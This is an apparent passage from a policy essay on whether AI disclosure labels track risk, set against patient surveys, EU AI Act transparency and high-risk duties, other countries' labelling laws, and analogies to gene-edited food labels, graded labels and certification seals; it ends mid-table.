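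The 22 per cent figure compares AI that is more accurate than 62 per cent of radiologists with AI that is more accurate than all of them, so it mostly shows that people care about accuracy. It does not measure the effect of adding AI, because every programme in the survey used it. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI lowered predicted participation by only 5.3 per cent, compared with giving both radiologists the AI's results.

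The survey found something close to blanket hostility, but only towards AI working alone. Pearce and colleagues used a version of the logit model to estimate how much extra accuracy would make up for a feature people dislike. The average respondent disliked AI replacing one radiologist about as much as a drop in accuracy that meant the AI outperformed 14 per cent fewer of all radiologists. The AI-averse group disliked full automation so much that even going from the worst possible accuracy to the best wouldn't have made up for it. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes a similar pattern in several other countries, where women generally support AI in screening but are less keen on AI working alone. Sweden was an exception.

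Far fewer women refused AI when they had a real choice. The GEMINI study tested AI in routine breast screening in the north-east of Scotland in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that women's invitation letters described the study and explained how to opt out. Of the 17,421 women who attended, 93 (0.5 per cent) opted out (de Vries, *Reporting Summary*). A computer error kept the AI from processing the images of another 4,992 women, far more than opted out.

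In an interview with Caffrey (2026) in *The future of AI in breast screening*, Gerald Lip, who led the project, gives a slightly higher figure of 124 refusals from 15,000 letters. Some of these women disliked AI in general, while others worried about their data or radiologists' jobs.

The 93 women who opted out of the AI check in GEMINI probably came to very little harm by doing so. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI only checked the images they had passed as normal. It led to 11 extra cancer diagnoses among about 11,000 women, an increase of 10.4 per cent according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. At that rate, the chance that any of the 93 missed a diagnosis by opting out was about 9 per cent.

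But GEMINI is weak evidence about AI that replaces radiologists, because nobody had to accept less human attention. The 0.5 per cent also includes only women who came to be screened. It leaves out any who stayed away because of the letter, and that kind of refusal is the most likely to do harm. To measure it, researchers would have to compare attendance with and without the letter.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, may provide better evidence. The plan is to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, and any woman can refuse AI by telling her centre, according to the University of Warwick (2026). If the trial also tracks who doesn't attend, it could show whether AI puts women off screening altogether.

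### Driverless taxis

It is less obvious what people would use instead of driverless taxis. Most people in the British survey were concerned about driverless cars. Someone who refuses to ride in one might take a taxi with a human driver or drive herself. She might also drive a car with a driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but relies on her to watch the road and take over.

These alternatives could have quite different crash rates. Suppose, using invented rates, that driverless taxis injure someone once every 2 million miles, human drivers once every million, and drivers with an assistance system once every 700,000 because some of them stop paying attention. A passenger who gives up the driverless taxi doubles the risk if she drives herself and nearly triples it if she relies on the assistance system. But if the assistance system prevented more crashes than it caused, it might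 be the safest of the three. A fair comparison has to use the same streets, times of day and kinds of crash, because a taxi that stays on slow city streets should injure fewer people than cars on country roads at night.

The name could also matter for driver assistance. A carmaker can sell it under a brand name that mentions neither AI nor "driverless", and the buyer still holds the steering wheel. Someone who is afraid of driverless cars might therefore accept driver assistance without thinking of it as AI. If it turned out to be riskier than driverless cars, hostility to driverless cars would be increasing the use of a riskier AI system.

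The number of rides is a poor measure of how many people avoid driverless taxis out of hostility. A company with a few hundred cars can fill them in a large city even if most residents refuse to get in. Hostility may have more effect through politicians, because a city council that bans driverless taxis takes them away from willing passengers too. Supermarkets did the same to willing buyers when they stopped selling milk from hormone-treated cows.

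### Why the shift might not happen

The simplest objection is that hostility often doesn't change what people use. Many people who worry about AI use it anyway, and nearly all the women in GEMINI accepted it. Hostility that affects only survey answers can't shift anyone to a riskier system. This argument is strongest where AI is added to human care or comes free with a phone, and weaker where people can easily find a rival product without AI.

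Hostility can also delay the adoption of systems that aren't good enough. In the Australian survey, the predicted fall in participation was largest for AI that was no better than many radiologists. A screening programme that responded by waiting for better AI would protect women from a worse service, but it would delay the benefits if the AI was already good enough, as the MASAI results suggest some AI now is.

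Companies may respond to hostility by making their products safer. According to Pearce and colleagues, about 18 per cent more people would take part in screening if the AI came from a local developer and represented all women than if it came from an international company and represented only most women. That gives a programme a good reason to seek AI trained on a wider range of patients. Soft drink makers similarly responded to California's warnings by changing their caramel colouring. But this works only if people can see the improvement, as they could in the survey but couldn't from a bare AI label.

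### A market with good and bad AI

The closest thing to a test of the mix of safer and riskier systems people adopt is a laboratory market in which they choose between good and bad AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality "lemons". The researchers varied the number of lemons and what participants knew about each system. Some learned nothing, some saw each system's accuracy, and one group also saw the quality of each system's data.

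Participants who got no information about the systems used AI less as the number of lemons rose, but not by nearly enough. They used it too little when there were few lemons and too much when there were many. Showing each system's accuracy didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them avoid most of the lemons. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, though it was smaller when lemons made up most of the market.

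People remained reluctant to use AI even when they had all the information. Participants who knew both accuracy and data quality avoided the lemons, but delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. This cost them around 20 per cent of what they could have earned by always delegating. The researchers suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. General dislike of AI could be another, but the experiment can't separate the two.

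This suggests that better information improves the mix even when total use stays the same. It doesn't show that hostility makes the mix worse, because everyone knew the systems were AI and the label didn't vary. The systems also couldn't be hidden, renamed or withdrawn from the market, and a wrong answer cost participants only a little money.

A direct test could use a health insurer's app that offers several symptom checkers with independently measured error rates, some with AI and some without, alongside a telephone line staffed by nurses. The insurer would randomly show some customers no label, others "uses AI" on every AI system, and others each system's error rate. Researchers would record which options people used over several months and how often those options missed a serious illness. If the safer AI systems lost a larger fraction of their users than the riskier ones under the "uses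 AI" label, hostility would have shifted the remaining AI users toward riskier systems. If half of AI users chose a risky system when shown no label, the study would need about 4,400 AI users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 53 per cent, which is manageable for a large insurer.

Such an experiment would still miss concealment and renaming, because developers wouldn't change their products for a few thousand customers. To measure these, a government could introduce a labelling rule in randomly chosen regions first. Researchers would have to test products from every region for undisclosed AI and measure their error rates, because a survey of labels would miss sellers who hide AI. They would also need to start before the political debate did, given what happened in Vermont.

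## Do today's disclosure laws track risk?

Governments have required AI notices without waiting for experiments like these. Most of their rules apply whenever a certain process is used, such as generating a picture with AI, regardless of the danger.

The table compares the main rules. "Danger" means a kind of use that lawmakers consider likely to do serious harm.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who sees the result | Process or danger? | Start date |
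|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots and agents | Direct interaction with AI, unless obvious | The user | Process | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, invisible marks | AI-generated images, audio, video or text | Detection software | Process | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) |
| EU, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Use of such a system on people | The people exposed to it | Process | 2 August 2026 |
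| EU, deepfakes | Realistic AI content that would falsely seem authentic | The viewer | Process, if it could deceive | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, public-interest text | AI text that no human has properly reviewed | The reader | Process, if unreviewed | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk documentation and registration | A listed use or a safety role in a product | Mostly regulators and business customers | Danger | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
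| EU, high-risk notice | A listed system helps decide about a person | That person | Danger | 2 December 2027 |
| China | AI-generated content | The viewer, and detection software | Process | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | Generative AI or "high-impact" AI | The user | Both | 22 January 2026 |
| India | Realistic AI-generated audio or visuals | The viewer | Process, if it could deceive | 20 February 2026 |
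| New York | An AI-generated performer in an advertisement | The viewer | Process | 9 June 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Output of large generative AI services | Detection software, and the viewer if the creator chooses | Process | 2 August 2026 |

### Europe's visible notices

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for notices. It divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally.

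A provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it. This rule covers chatbots, voice assistants, companion robots and agents that make bookings or send email. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a general statement on a website that its services use AI does not satisfy the rule. A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It accepts that this is obvious with a coding assistant for professional developers, but not with a helpdesk chatbot on a public website.

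Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must also mark the output so that software can detect it. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission hasn't identified any single technique that meets the act's standard, so providers have to combine several, such as metadata and watermarks. Generators already on the market in August had a grace period to comply, which ended on 2 December 2026.

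Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by physical characteristics, for example by estimating their age from their face. They must also label deepfakes, which the act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission also counts depictions of subjects that don't exist but plausibly could. The labeling duty applies even if the deployer has good intentions. Films, satire and other evidently creative works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

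AI-written text needs a label if a deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It doesn't need one if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, so a spelling check doesn't count. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text.

All four duties have exceptions for law enforcement, though a chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still identify itself. Breaking the rules can cost a large company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But enforcement can begin only once member states have set up their supervisory authorities (Data Protection Report, 2026).

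A voluntary code of practice gives companies a standard way to comply with the rules on marking, deepfakes and text. PPC Land (2026) reports that independent experts drafted it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have judged it adequate, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods work, and the Commission suggests comparing them with the code's measures point by point.

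### Deception as a risk

The European Commission's page for *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describes "transparency risks" as one of the AI Act's four risk categories. Article 50 therefore tracks the risk that people will mistake AI for a human or fabricated content for a genuine record, but not the risk that a chatbot will give bad advice after identifying itself as AI.

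Article 50 is also much narrower than a universal AI label. Friedman (2026) emphasises in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* that most AI-assisted work falls outside it. The Commission's examples of content that needs no visible label include AI-written fantasy novels, cartoons and a video of mice arguing about cheese.

The text rule comes closest to signalling risk. An AI-written article comparing diets for people with a particular disease needs a label unless somebody has checked it. A reader who knows the rule can infer from a label that probably nobody checked the article, and so has good reason to be careful. But few readers are likely to know the rule. A cautious newspaper may also label articles that its editors have checked, and a careless publisher may leave unchecked articles unlabelled.

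The deepfake rule tracks risk less well. If a company makes a realistic avatar of its chief executive to congratulate the staff, it has to label the video. Someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity doesn't have to label it, even if it shows a neighbour committing a crime. The post may break other laws, and the generator should have marked the file as AI-generated, but viewers may still see no label.

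Chatbot notices vary somewhat with risk. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice, and where users might become emotionally dependent. If a companion app gives three reminders and a shoe shop's chatbot gives one, people will probably find the app more annoying rather than infer that it is riskier. The reminders disclose only that users are talking to AI, much like the plain notice that had no detectable effect in the experiment with a flattering chatbot.

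### The high-risk duties and their new dates

The AI Act also classifies systems by risk. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, or if it has a safety role in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Its provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so humans can oversee it. The provider must also show that the system meets the act's requirements and attach the CE mark, the EU's general mark of conformity. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses compliance itself.

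These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the sections of the act that define high-risk systems and set out the duties of their makers and users. The requirement to register in an EU database is in a later section but depends on the same definition, so it is presumably delayed too.

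One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to specify how a provider can meet requirements such as accuracy and risk management. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

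Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the duties even after the new dates. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays materially the same. Article 50 has no such exemption for chatbots, so providers must already make sure that even old chatbots identify themselves as AI, while an old hiring tool could remain outside the high-risk rules for years. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to redesign a model, even where a new design would be safer.

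Providers also have some influence over the classification, because they can conclude that their Annex III system isn't high-risk if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for these systems, but lawmakers rejected the idea. Regulators will therefore have a list of systems whose makers say they are exempt, which should make it harder for careless providers to avoid regulators' notice.

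### Who will see the risk classification

The most useful information about a high-risk system will go to the organisation that uses it. The AI Act requires instructions for use that include the system's accuracy and known risks. A hospital choosing between two triage systems could compare their accuracy figures, much as participants in the laboratory market did to avoid the "lemons". Patients, who don't choose the software, won't normally see the instructions. For systems like this, a classification the public doesn't see may still reach the people whose choice matters most.

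The public will be able to search much of the EU database, but the entries for policing and migration will be in a restricted section. The CE mark, which also appears on toys and toasters, may be visible, but it indicates that a product meets the rules, not that it is dangerous.

The act does include one direct notice based on risk. Under a duty that has been postponed, when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that person that it is using a high-risk AI system on them. This notice would be more informative than "uses AI" because low-risk systems wouldn't carry it.

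The next table applies these rules to seven systems. The last column assumes each system is new enough for the high-risk duties to cover it.

| System | High-risk under the act? | Visible AI Act notice in December 2026? | Visible notice once all duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's helpdesk chatbot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic avatar of a chief executive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emotion recognition in a computer game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
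| Software that scores loan applicants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emergency triage software | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that reads breast scans | Usually, as a medical device | No | No |
| Noise reduction in a phone camera | No | No | No |

For now, the most visible notices are largely separate from the AI Act's risk classification. The main exception is emotion recognition, which appears in both Article 50 and Annex III. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks gained time on high-risk systems but still had to disclose chatbots from August. A bank must therefore tell a customer that she is using AI when she asks a chatbot for the branch's opening hours, but the AI Act doesn't yet require it to tell her that AI scored her loan application. EU data protection law does, however, already give people some information about fully automated decisions.

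The camera and the triage software from the opening examples both currently lack a notice. The Commission lists noise reduction among the minor edits that don't usually create a deepfake. It also exempts diagnostic assistants meant only for trained health professionals, and decision-support systems that work in the background. So Europe has left many safe and many dangerous systems unlabelled, and has labelled some systems that talk or look like people.

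That could still affect what people adopt. Suppose a patient can ask a hospital's well-tested chatbot about a rash or visit a clinic where staff consult less accurate software in the background. Only the chatbot carries an AI notice. If the patient dislikes AI and assumes the clinic uses none because it doesn't mention any, the notice makes her more likely to choose the riskier system.

When the high-risk notice arrives, it may lead a patient to turn from a hospital's AI to a general-purpose chatbot that carries only the ordinary AI notice. The hospital's system would have documentation, logs and human oversight, and the chatbot might have none of these. The term "high-risk" refers to the kind of use, but a patient could easily read it as a judgment of the hospital's system.

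### Rules outside Europe

China's labelling measures cover more content than the EU's visible labels. They require AI-generated images, audio and video to carry both visible labels and hidden marks in the metadata (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). Platforms must check for the hidden marks and tell viewers whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be. These grades reflect how sure the platform is that AI made the post, so a harmless holiday card with an intact mark gets a firmer label than a forged photograph without one.

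India's rules cover synthetic audio and visuals that look or sound real. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to fill at least a tenth of a picture, but the final version in February 2026 requires only that the label be prominent. The final rules exempt routine editing done in good faith. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical tools to check their answers.

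New York requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement includes a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated figure that seems human but isn't recognisable as any real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law requires a disclosure for an AI-generated woman eating yoghurt but not for a human actor praising a dangerous diet pill. Still, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the law, and the disclosure works fairly well for viewers who want advertisers to hire actors, whatever the product's risks.

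California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. Lawmakers moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms starting in 2027. Because users decide whether to add the visible label, someone who wants to deceive people can leave it off, and viewers would have to use the detection tool to find out that the content is AI-generated.

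South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to combining the two kinds of trigger. A company must tell users in advance if its product uses generative AI, and also if it uses high-impact AI, a category that includes uses in healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. The notice could signal risk if it makes clear which of the two applies. If companies use the same wording for both, a drawing app and a diagnostic system will carry the same notice. The law also distinguishes users from people affected by a system, so a hospital that buys diagnostic software may receive the notice while its patients don't. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

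### The retailers' sofa

Retailers are already disputing which AI content could deceive people. According to Claims Journal's *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (2026), EuroCommerce, a retail association whose members include Amazon, H&M and Ikea, wrote to the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in June. It asked her to exempt AI-generated advertisements that aren't meant to mislead, such as one that shows a real sofa in an invented living room. It argued that retailers would otherwise have to label so much content that the labels would lose their value.

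This is the over-warning argument, and an invented example shows when it works. Suppose a shopping site has 10,000 pictures, 6,000 of them made with AI. Of the AI pictures, 150 mislead buyers about the product, as do 50 of the other 4,000. If the site labels every AI picture, 2.5 per cent of labelled pictures are misleading, compared with 1.25 per cent of the rest. If it instead labels only the 500 pictures in which AI changed how the product itself looks, and these include all 150 misleading AI pictures, 30 per cent of labelled pictures are misleading, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the rest.

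Retailers also have a commercial reason to want fewer labels, since disclosing AI in an advertisement seems to reduce clicks. The German retailer Zalando says AI has cut its content production costs by 90 per cent, so a good deal of money depends on the definition.

The final guidelines, published a month after the letter, gave retailers part of what they wanted. A picture of a real product against an AI-generated background needs no label unless it is likely to mislead people about the product. An AI-generated picture needs a label if it makes the product look better than it is. The Commission did not accept the retailer's intention as the test. Realistic AI-generated people can also count as deepfakes, which matters to H&M and Zara because both use AI clones of models.

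This is close to the narrower label in the example. It separates misleading pictures from harmless ones much better than "made with AI" would, but retailers have to judge whether a cushion looks plumper than it should, and some will be lenient.

### Naming the system and the harm

Consumer advocates object to broad AI rules for almost the opposite reason. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) argue that lawmakers should name a particular technology, setting or harm instead of regulating "AI". Williams works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Winters for the Consumer Federation of America, both American advocacy groups. They point out that people use "AI" for spam filters, fingerprint readers, therapy chatbots and software that decides who gets public benefits. They consider the term marketing and would call all of these "automated systems".

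Their main worry is that vague language helps companies avoid regulation. If every proposal is about "AI", a company can present a modest rule for one product as a threat to technological progress, perhaps even to a cure for cancer. They suggest rules such as these:

- make it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented
- require developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before anyone uses or sells them
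- ban chatbots from providing therapy.

None of these is a label. The retailers want fewer notices, while Williams and Winters want stronger rules that mostly don't depend on people reading notices. A ban on therapy chatbots would remove good ones along with bad, so a rule can name a system precisely and still not track risk. The testing requirement would do more to reveal which systems are dangerous.

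The EU has also tried the specific approach. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, as well as those that generate child sexual abuse material. The EU needed a long explanatory passage to define the ban, covering which body parts count, how realistic a picture must be, how consent works, and which safeguards a general-purpose image generator needs for its provider to comply. Such detail is worth the trouble for a severe harm that almost everyone recognises, but it would be much harder to write for every way a chatbot could give bad advice.

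### Why regulators label the process

The practical argument for a process trigger is that it is easier to check than one based on danger. A company knows whether it used AI to make a video, and its files may prove it. To show that the video is harmful, a regulator might have to establish who would see it, what they would believe and what they would do next. The EU's timetable supports this argument, since its rules on notices started on time while its duties based on danger are on hold until experts finish standards they have spent more than three years preparing. California's Proposition 65 also shows that a trigger based on danger can produce many useless warnings if the threshold is low.

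But the advantage is smaller than it sounds, because outsiders often can't tell whether AI made something, and a hidden mark doesn't help if somebody has removed it. The Commission also needed 50 pages to explain when its notices apply, largely because it tried to limit them to content that could deceive. A simple "made with AI" rule would be easier to enforce but would label far more harmless content.

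Regulators also require disclosure because they regard deception as a harm in itself and as a means to other harms, including fraud, impersonation and the manipulation of voters. Someone who confides in a chatbot believing it is a nurse has been wronged even if its advice is good. The European Commission adds that people who know they are dealing with AI can decide how far to trust it and avoid relying on it too much.

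The argument about deception is strongest for chatbots and fake recordings, because people are mistaken about the process itself. It justifies telling the patient that she is talking to software. To decide how far to trust that software, she would also need to know how often it is wrong, which Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her.

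## How could disclosure rules keep risk signals informative?

Regulators can use a notice to separate dangerous AI systems from harmless ones either by keeping it off the harmless ones or by putting it on every system and varying its contents from one to the next. Both approaches already exist for food, appliances or medicines, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

### Splitting the category

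The European Union is narrowing one of its process labels. Since a 2018 court ruling, it has treated gene-edited plants as GMOs, so food made from them needs a GMO label. On 17 June 2026, lawmakers adopted a regulation that will exempt many of these plants from the GMO rules. The European Commission says the regulation applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, the GMO rules cover all gene-edited plants.

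The law concerns plants that developers make with new genomic techniques (NGTs). These techniques change DNA at chosen places, or add DNA from plants that breeders could cross with the original. Plants containing DNA from unrelated species remain under the GMO rules. An NGT plant belongs in category 1 if its genetic changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) gives the criteria:

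- An edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or delete any number of them.
- No more than three such edits may fall within one protein-coding sequence.
- Longer pieces of DNA that developers add or move must be continuous, and must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting combination already exists among plants that breeders can use.
- The plant may have no more than 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so it could have 120.

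A plant goes in category 2, however few changes it has, if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance. Herbicide tolerance can lead farmers to spray more and weeds to become resistant, and the insecticidal substance might also kill pollinators.

Once officials confirm that a plant is in category 1, it needs no GMO risk assessment, and food made from it needs no label. Seed bags must still be marked "NGT-1", and a public database will list the varieties, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a consumer label.

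A conventionally bred plant that tolerates herbicides falls into neither category, so the process still determines which plants the law covers. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* is therefore only partly right to describe the law as regulating the final plant instead of the process.

The best evidence for leaving the label off category 1 comes from a survey in Germany and Spain. Casati, Varacca and colleagues (2025), in *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs) and Consumer Perception*, asked people how likely they were to buy foods under several labelling schemes. A separate "NGT" label reduced purchase intentions about as much as a "GMO" label did. When NGT food had no label, people were about as willing to buy it as a rival product marked "non-NGT". So a new name for the milder category would probably not have helped, although the survey measured stated intentions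 rather than actual purchases.

Opponents object that the criteria don't measure risk. ANSES, France's food safety agency, pointed out in *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023) that the draft criteria ignored changes in how a plant functions, and concluded that risks to health and the environment could not be ruled out. Bohle, Schneider and colleagues applied the draft criteria to plants that companies were already developing in *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?* (2024). Of the 85 plants they could classify that the law would affect, 80 fell into category 1. One of the 80 was a drought-tolerant tree tobacco that might invade dry habitats. They also described a patented method for editing maize, with changes small enough for category 1, so that its own RNA would kill a pest.

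The final law is stricter than that draft. Seven of the 80 plants were herbicide-tolerant and would now be in category 2. That leaves 73 of 85, or 86 per cent, if the other changes to the criteria make no difference. The maize might also be excluded as insecticidal, though lawyers could argue over whether an edited RNA molecule is a "known insecticidal substance".

In *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024), the European Food Safety Authority's experts agreed with the French agency that the size of an edit doesn't reveal its consequences, and wrote that the criteria are "not meant to define levels of risk". They defended the criteria by comparing the edits with mutations that already occur in crops. A maize plant naturally acquires 20 to 30 new mutations in every generation. Breeders who use radiation or chemicals cause thousands of times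 more at random, and their crops need no GMO label. By this reasoning, Category 1 plants are no riskier as a group than the unlabelled plants they would replace, even if some of them are risky.

That is a sensible standard for AI too, since it compares a system with what people would use otherwise. But nobody could apply it to AI by counting changes, because two versions of a triage model might differ in millions of numerical settings and give the same advice, while a one-line change to a chatbot's instructions could make it dangerous. An AI version of category 1 would need tests of what a system does.

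### A visible notice for danger and a record for the rest

Another design separates two jobs that a "made with AI" label tries to do at once, alerting people to important uses of AI and documenting the rest. People would see a notice only when AI could cause serious harm or change something that matters to their decision, such as a diagnosis or the appearance of a sofa. Everything else would have a machine-readable record of how AI was used, which anyone could look up. CAST would require labels only where scientists have proved harm, whereas this design could require a notice without that proof if a failure would be serious.

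Japan keeps a similar record for gene-edited fish. QR codes on packages link to an official database, and *Genome-Edited Fish in the Field* credits them with helping to maintain trust. But the system has had little use, because few gene-edited products have reached Japanese shoppers. Ishii (2025), in *Consumer choices regarding genome-edited food crops*, found that only one of four approved crops was on sale to consumers.

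In *Unspectacular Feed*, the most detailed trial of such a record for AI, creators listed the AI techniques they had used on an image, explained why, and marked the altered areas. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said this helped them decide how far to trust an image. In 26 of 135 judgements, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in what the picture showed. A plain "AI" label makes it hard to separate the honesty of a disclosure from the reliability of the picture.

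However, the records themselves were unreliable. All 15 creators received the same fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike. Nine classed it as a simulated scene, two as an extended scene, two as visual enhancement, one as a simulation of a public figure, and one as audio cleanup, although the picture had no sound. As far as anyone can tell, these people were trying to describe their work honestly, and a dishonest creator could produce even less accurate records.

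Provenance records also get lost. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues of four large platforms, which labelled only 61 per cent of test uploads with standard provenance signals and commonly stripped the signals out. AI-detection software can fill some of the gap, but the detector in *Unspectacular Feed* found 73 per cent of fully generated images and only 35 per cent of partly edited ones.

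These failures matter less here than they would for a visible AI label, because losing the record for a harmless holiday card puts nobody in more danger. The design depends much more on the danger notice, and somebody has to decide when it applies. Lists of uses are the most practical basis for that decision, because a hospital knows whether it is using software to sort patients, but nobody can predict which patient the software will fail. In the wording experiments described earlier, naming the danger also reduced belief in misleading posts more than naming AI did, so a danger notice should affect behaviour more than an AI label where it appears.

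### Grading the label

Some product labels show a grade from good to bad, so they can appear on every product and still distinguish better products from worse ones. *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2025) proposes graded labels for medical devices that use AI. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 of these devices but has no labelling standard designed for them.

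Gerke, a law professor, proposes two "AI Facts" labels modelled on the nutrition labels on food, one for health professionals and one for patients. They would include details such as the race, ethnicity and gender of the people in the training data. A simpler label on the front would show the main information. She also suggests a phone app, and symbols such as one for "trustworthy AI", according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper*. In an earlier article, *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2023), she argued that the label should update itself if the device continues to learn.

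Nobody has tested whether such labels help patients or doctors choose better devices, but there is good evidence from food. GHAI's *Summary Score Evidence Sheet* (2026) describes a trial, published by Dubois and colleagues in 2021, that tested four front-of-package labels on 1,266 products in 60 French supermarkets. The most effective was Nutri-Score, a coloured scale from A to E. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14 per cent and had no effect on purchases of the others. The nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by only 2.5 per cent, and the effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

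A graded label can shift people towards better products, which a bare process label can't do, but the shift may be small. Food shoppers already have habits and can taste the difference, so grades might matter more for a symptom checker, which buyers know little else about.

Companies respond to grades as well, most visibly near a threshold. Chile requires black warning labels on food with more than a set amount of sugar or calories. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that many manufacturers changed their recipes, and that products then clustered just below the limits. Shoppers switched away from labelled products mainly when they had wrongly believed those products to be healthy, which is encouraging for risk labels. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found the same clustering among American refrigerators, many of which only just met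 the Energy Star requirement.

An invented example shows how clustering could affect AI grades. Suppose a triage tool earns a B if it misses fewer than 20 emergencies in 1,000. A developer whose tool misses 22 has a strong reason to improve it to 19. One whose tool misses 40 may not bother, and one whose tool misses 12 gains nothing from reaching 11 unless an A is close. The developer at 22 could reach 19 by making the tool safer for patients, but could also do it by tuning the tool to the cases in the official test, which would raise the grade without reducing patients' risk.

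Grades can also lose their meaning as products improve. By 2021, most fridges and dishwashers in the EU were rated A+, A++ or A+++, so regulators reset the scale to run from A to G and left the top class almost empty. AI improves faster than appliances do, so regulators would have to reset AI grades often.

The main objection to Gerke's proposal is that one grade can't fit every hospital. Gerke herself notes that a tool's performance depends on its patients, that hospitals would normally need to validate it again, and that American developers run almost no clinical trials of AI tools. A grade not backed by a trial would look more certain than the evidence is. But the detailed labels could list what nobody has tested, and a regulator could withhold the front label until a tool has proper evidence. Showing the underlying number next to the grade would also reduce the damage thresholds do, because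 19 and 12 would no longer look the same.

### Seals from outside testers

A certification seal transfers the checking to somebody with the skill and access to do it. It suits credence attributes such as safety.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about certification seals and surveyed 302 others. The seal raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in low-stakes situations, and raised both more in high-stakes ones. This suggests a seal could offset some of the label penalty where careful developers most need to stand out.

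The AI systems in that study were hypothetical and none was safer than another, so the study doesn't show that seals help people choose safer systems. A worthless seal might have raised trust just as much, giving people false reassurance. This has happened online. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a seal from the privacy company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites have more to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe's tests were not strict enough to keep them out.

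The strictness of the test therefore determines what the seal means. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 AI systems are high-risk. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the developers of high-risk systems apply for a seal, compared with 60 per cent of the developers of low-risk systems. The test passes 95 per cent of the low-risk applicants.

| High-risk applicants that pass | Chance that a system with the seal is high-risk | Chance that a system without it is high-risk |
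|---|---|---|
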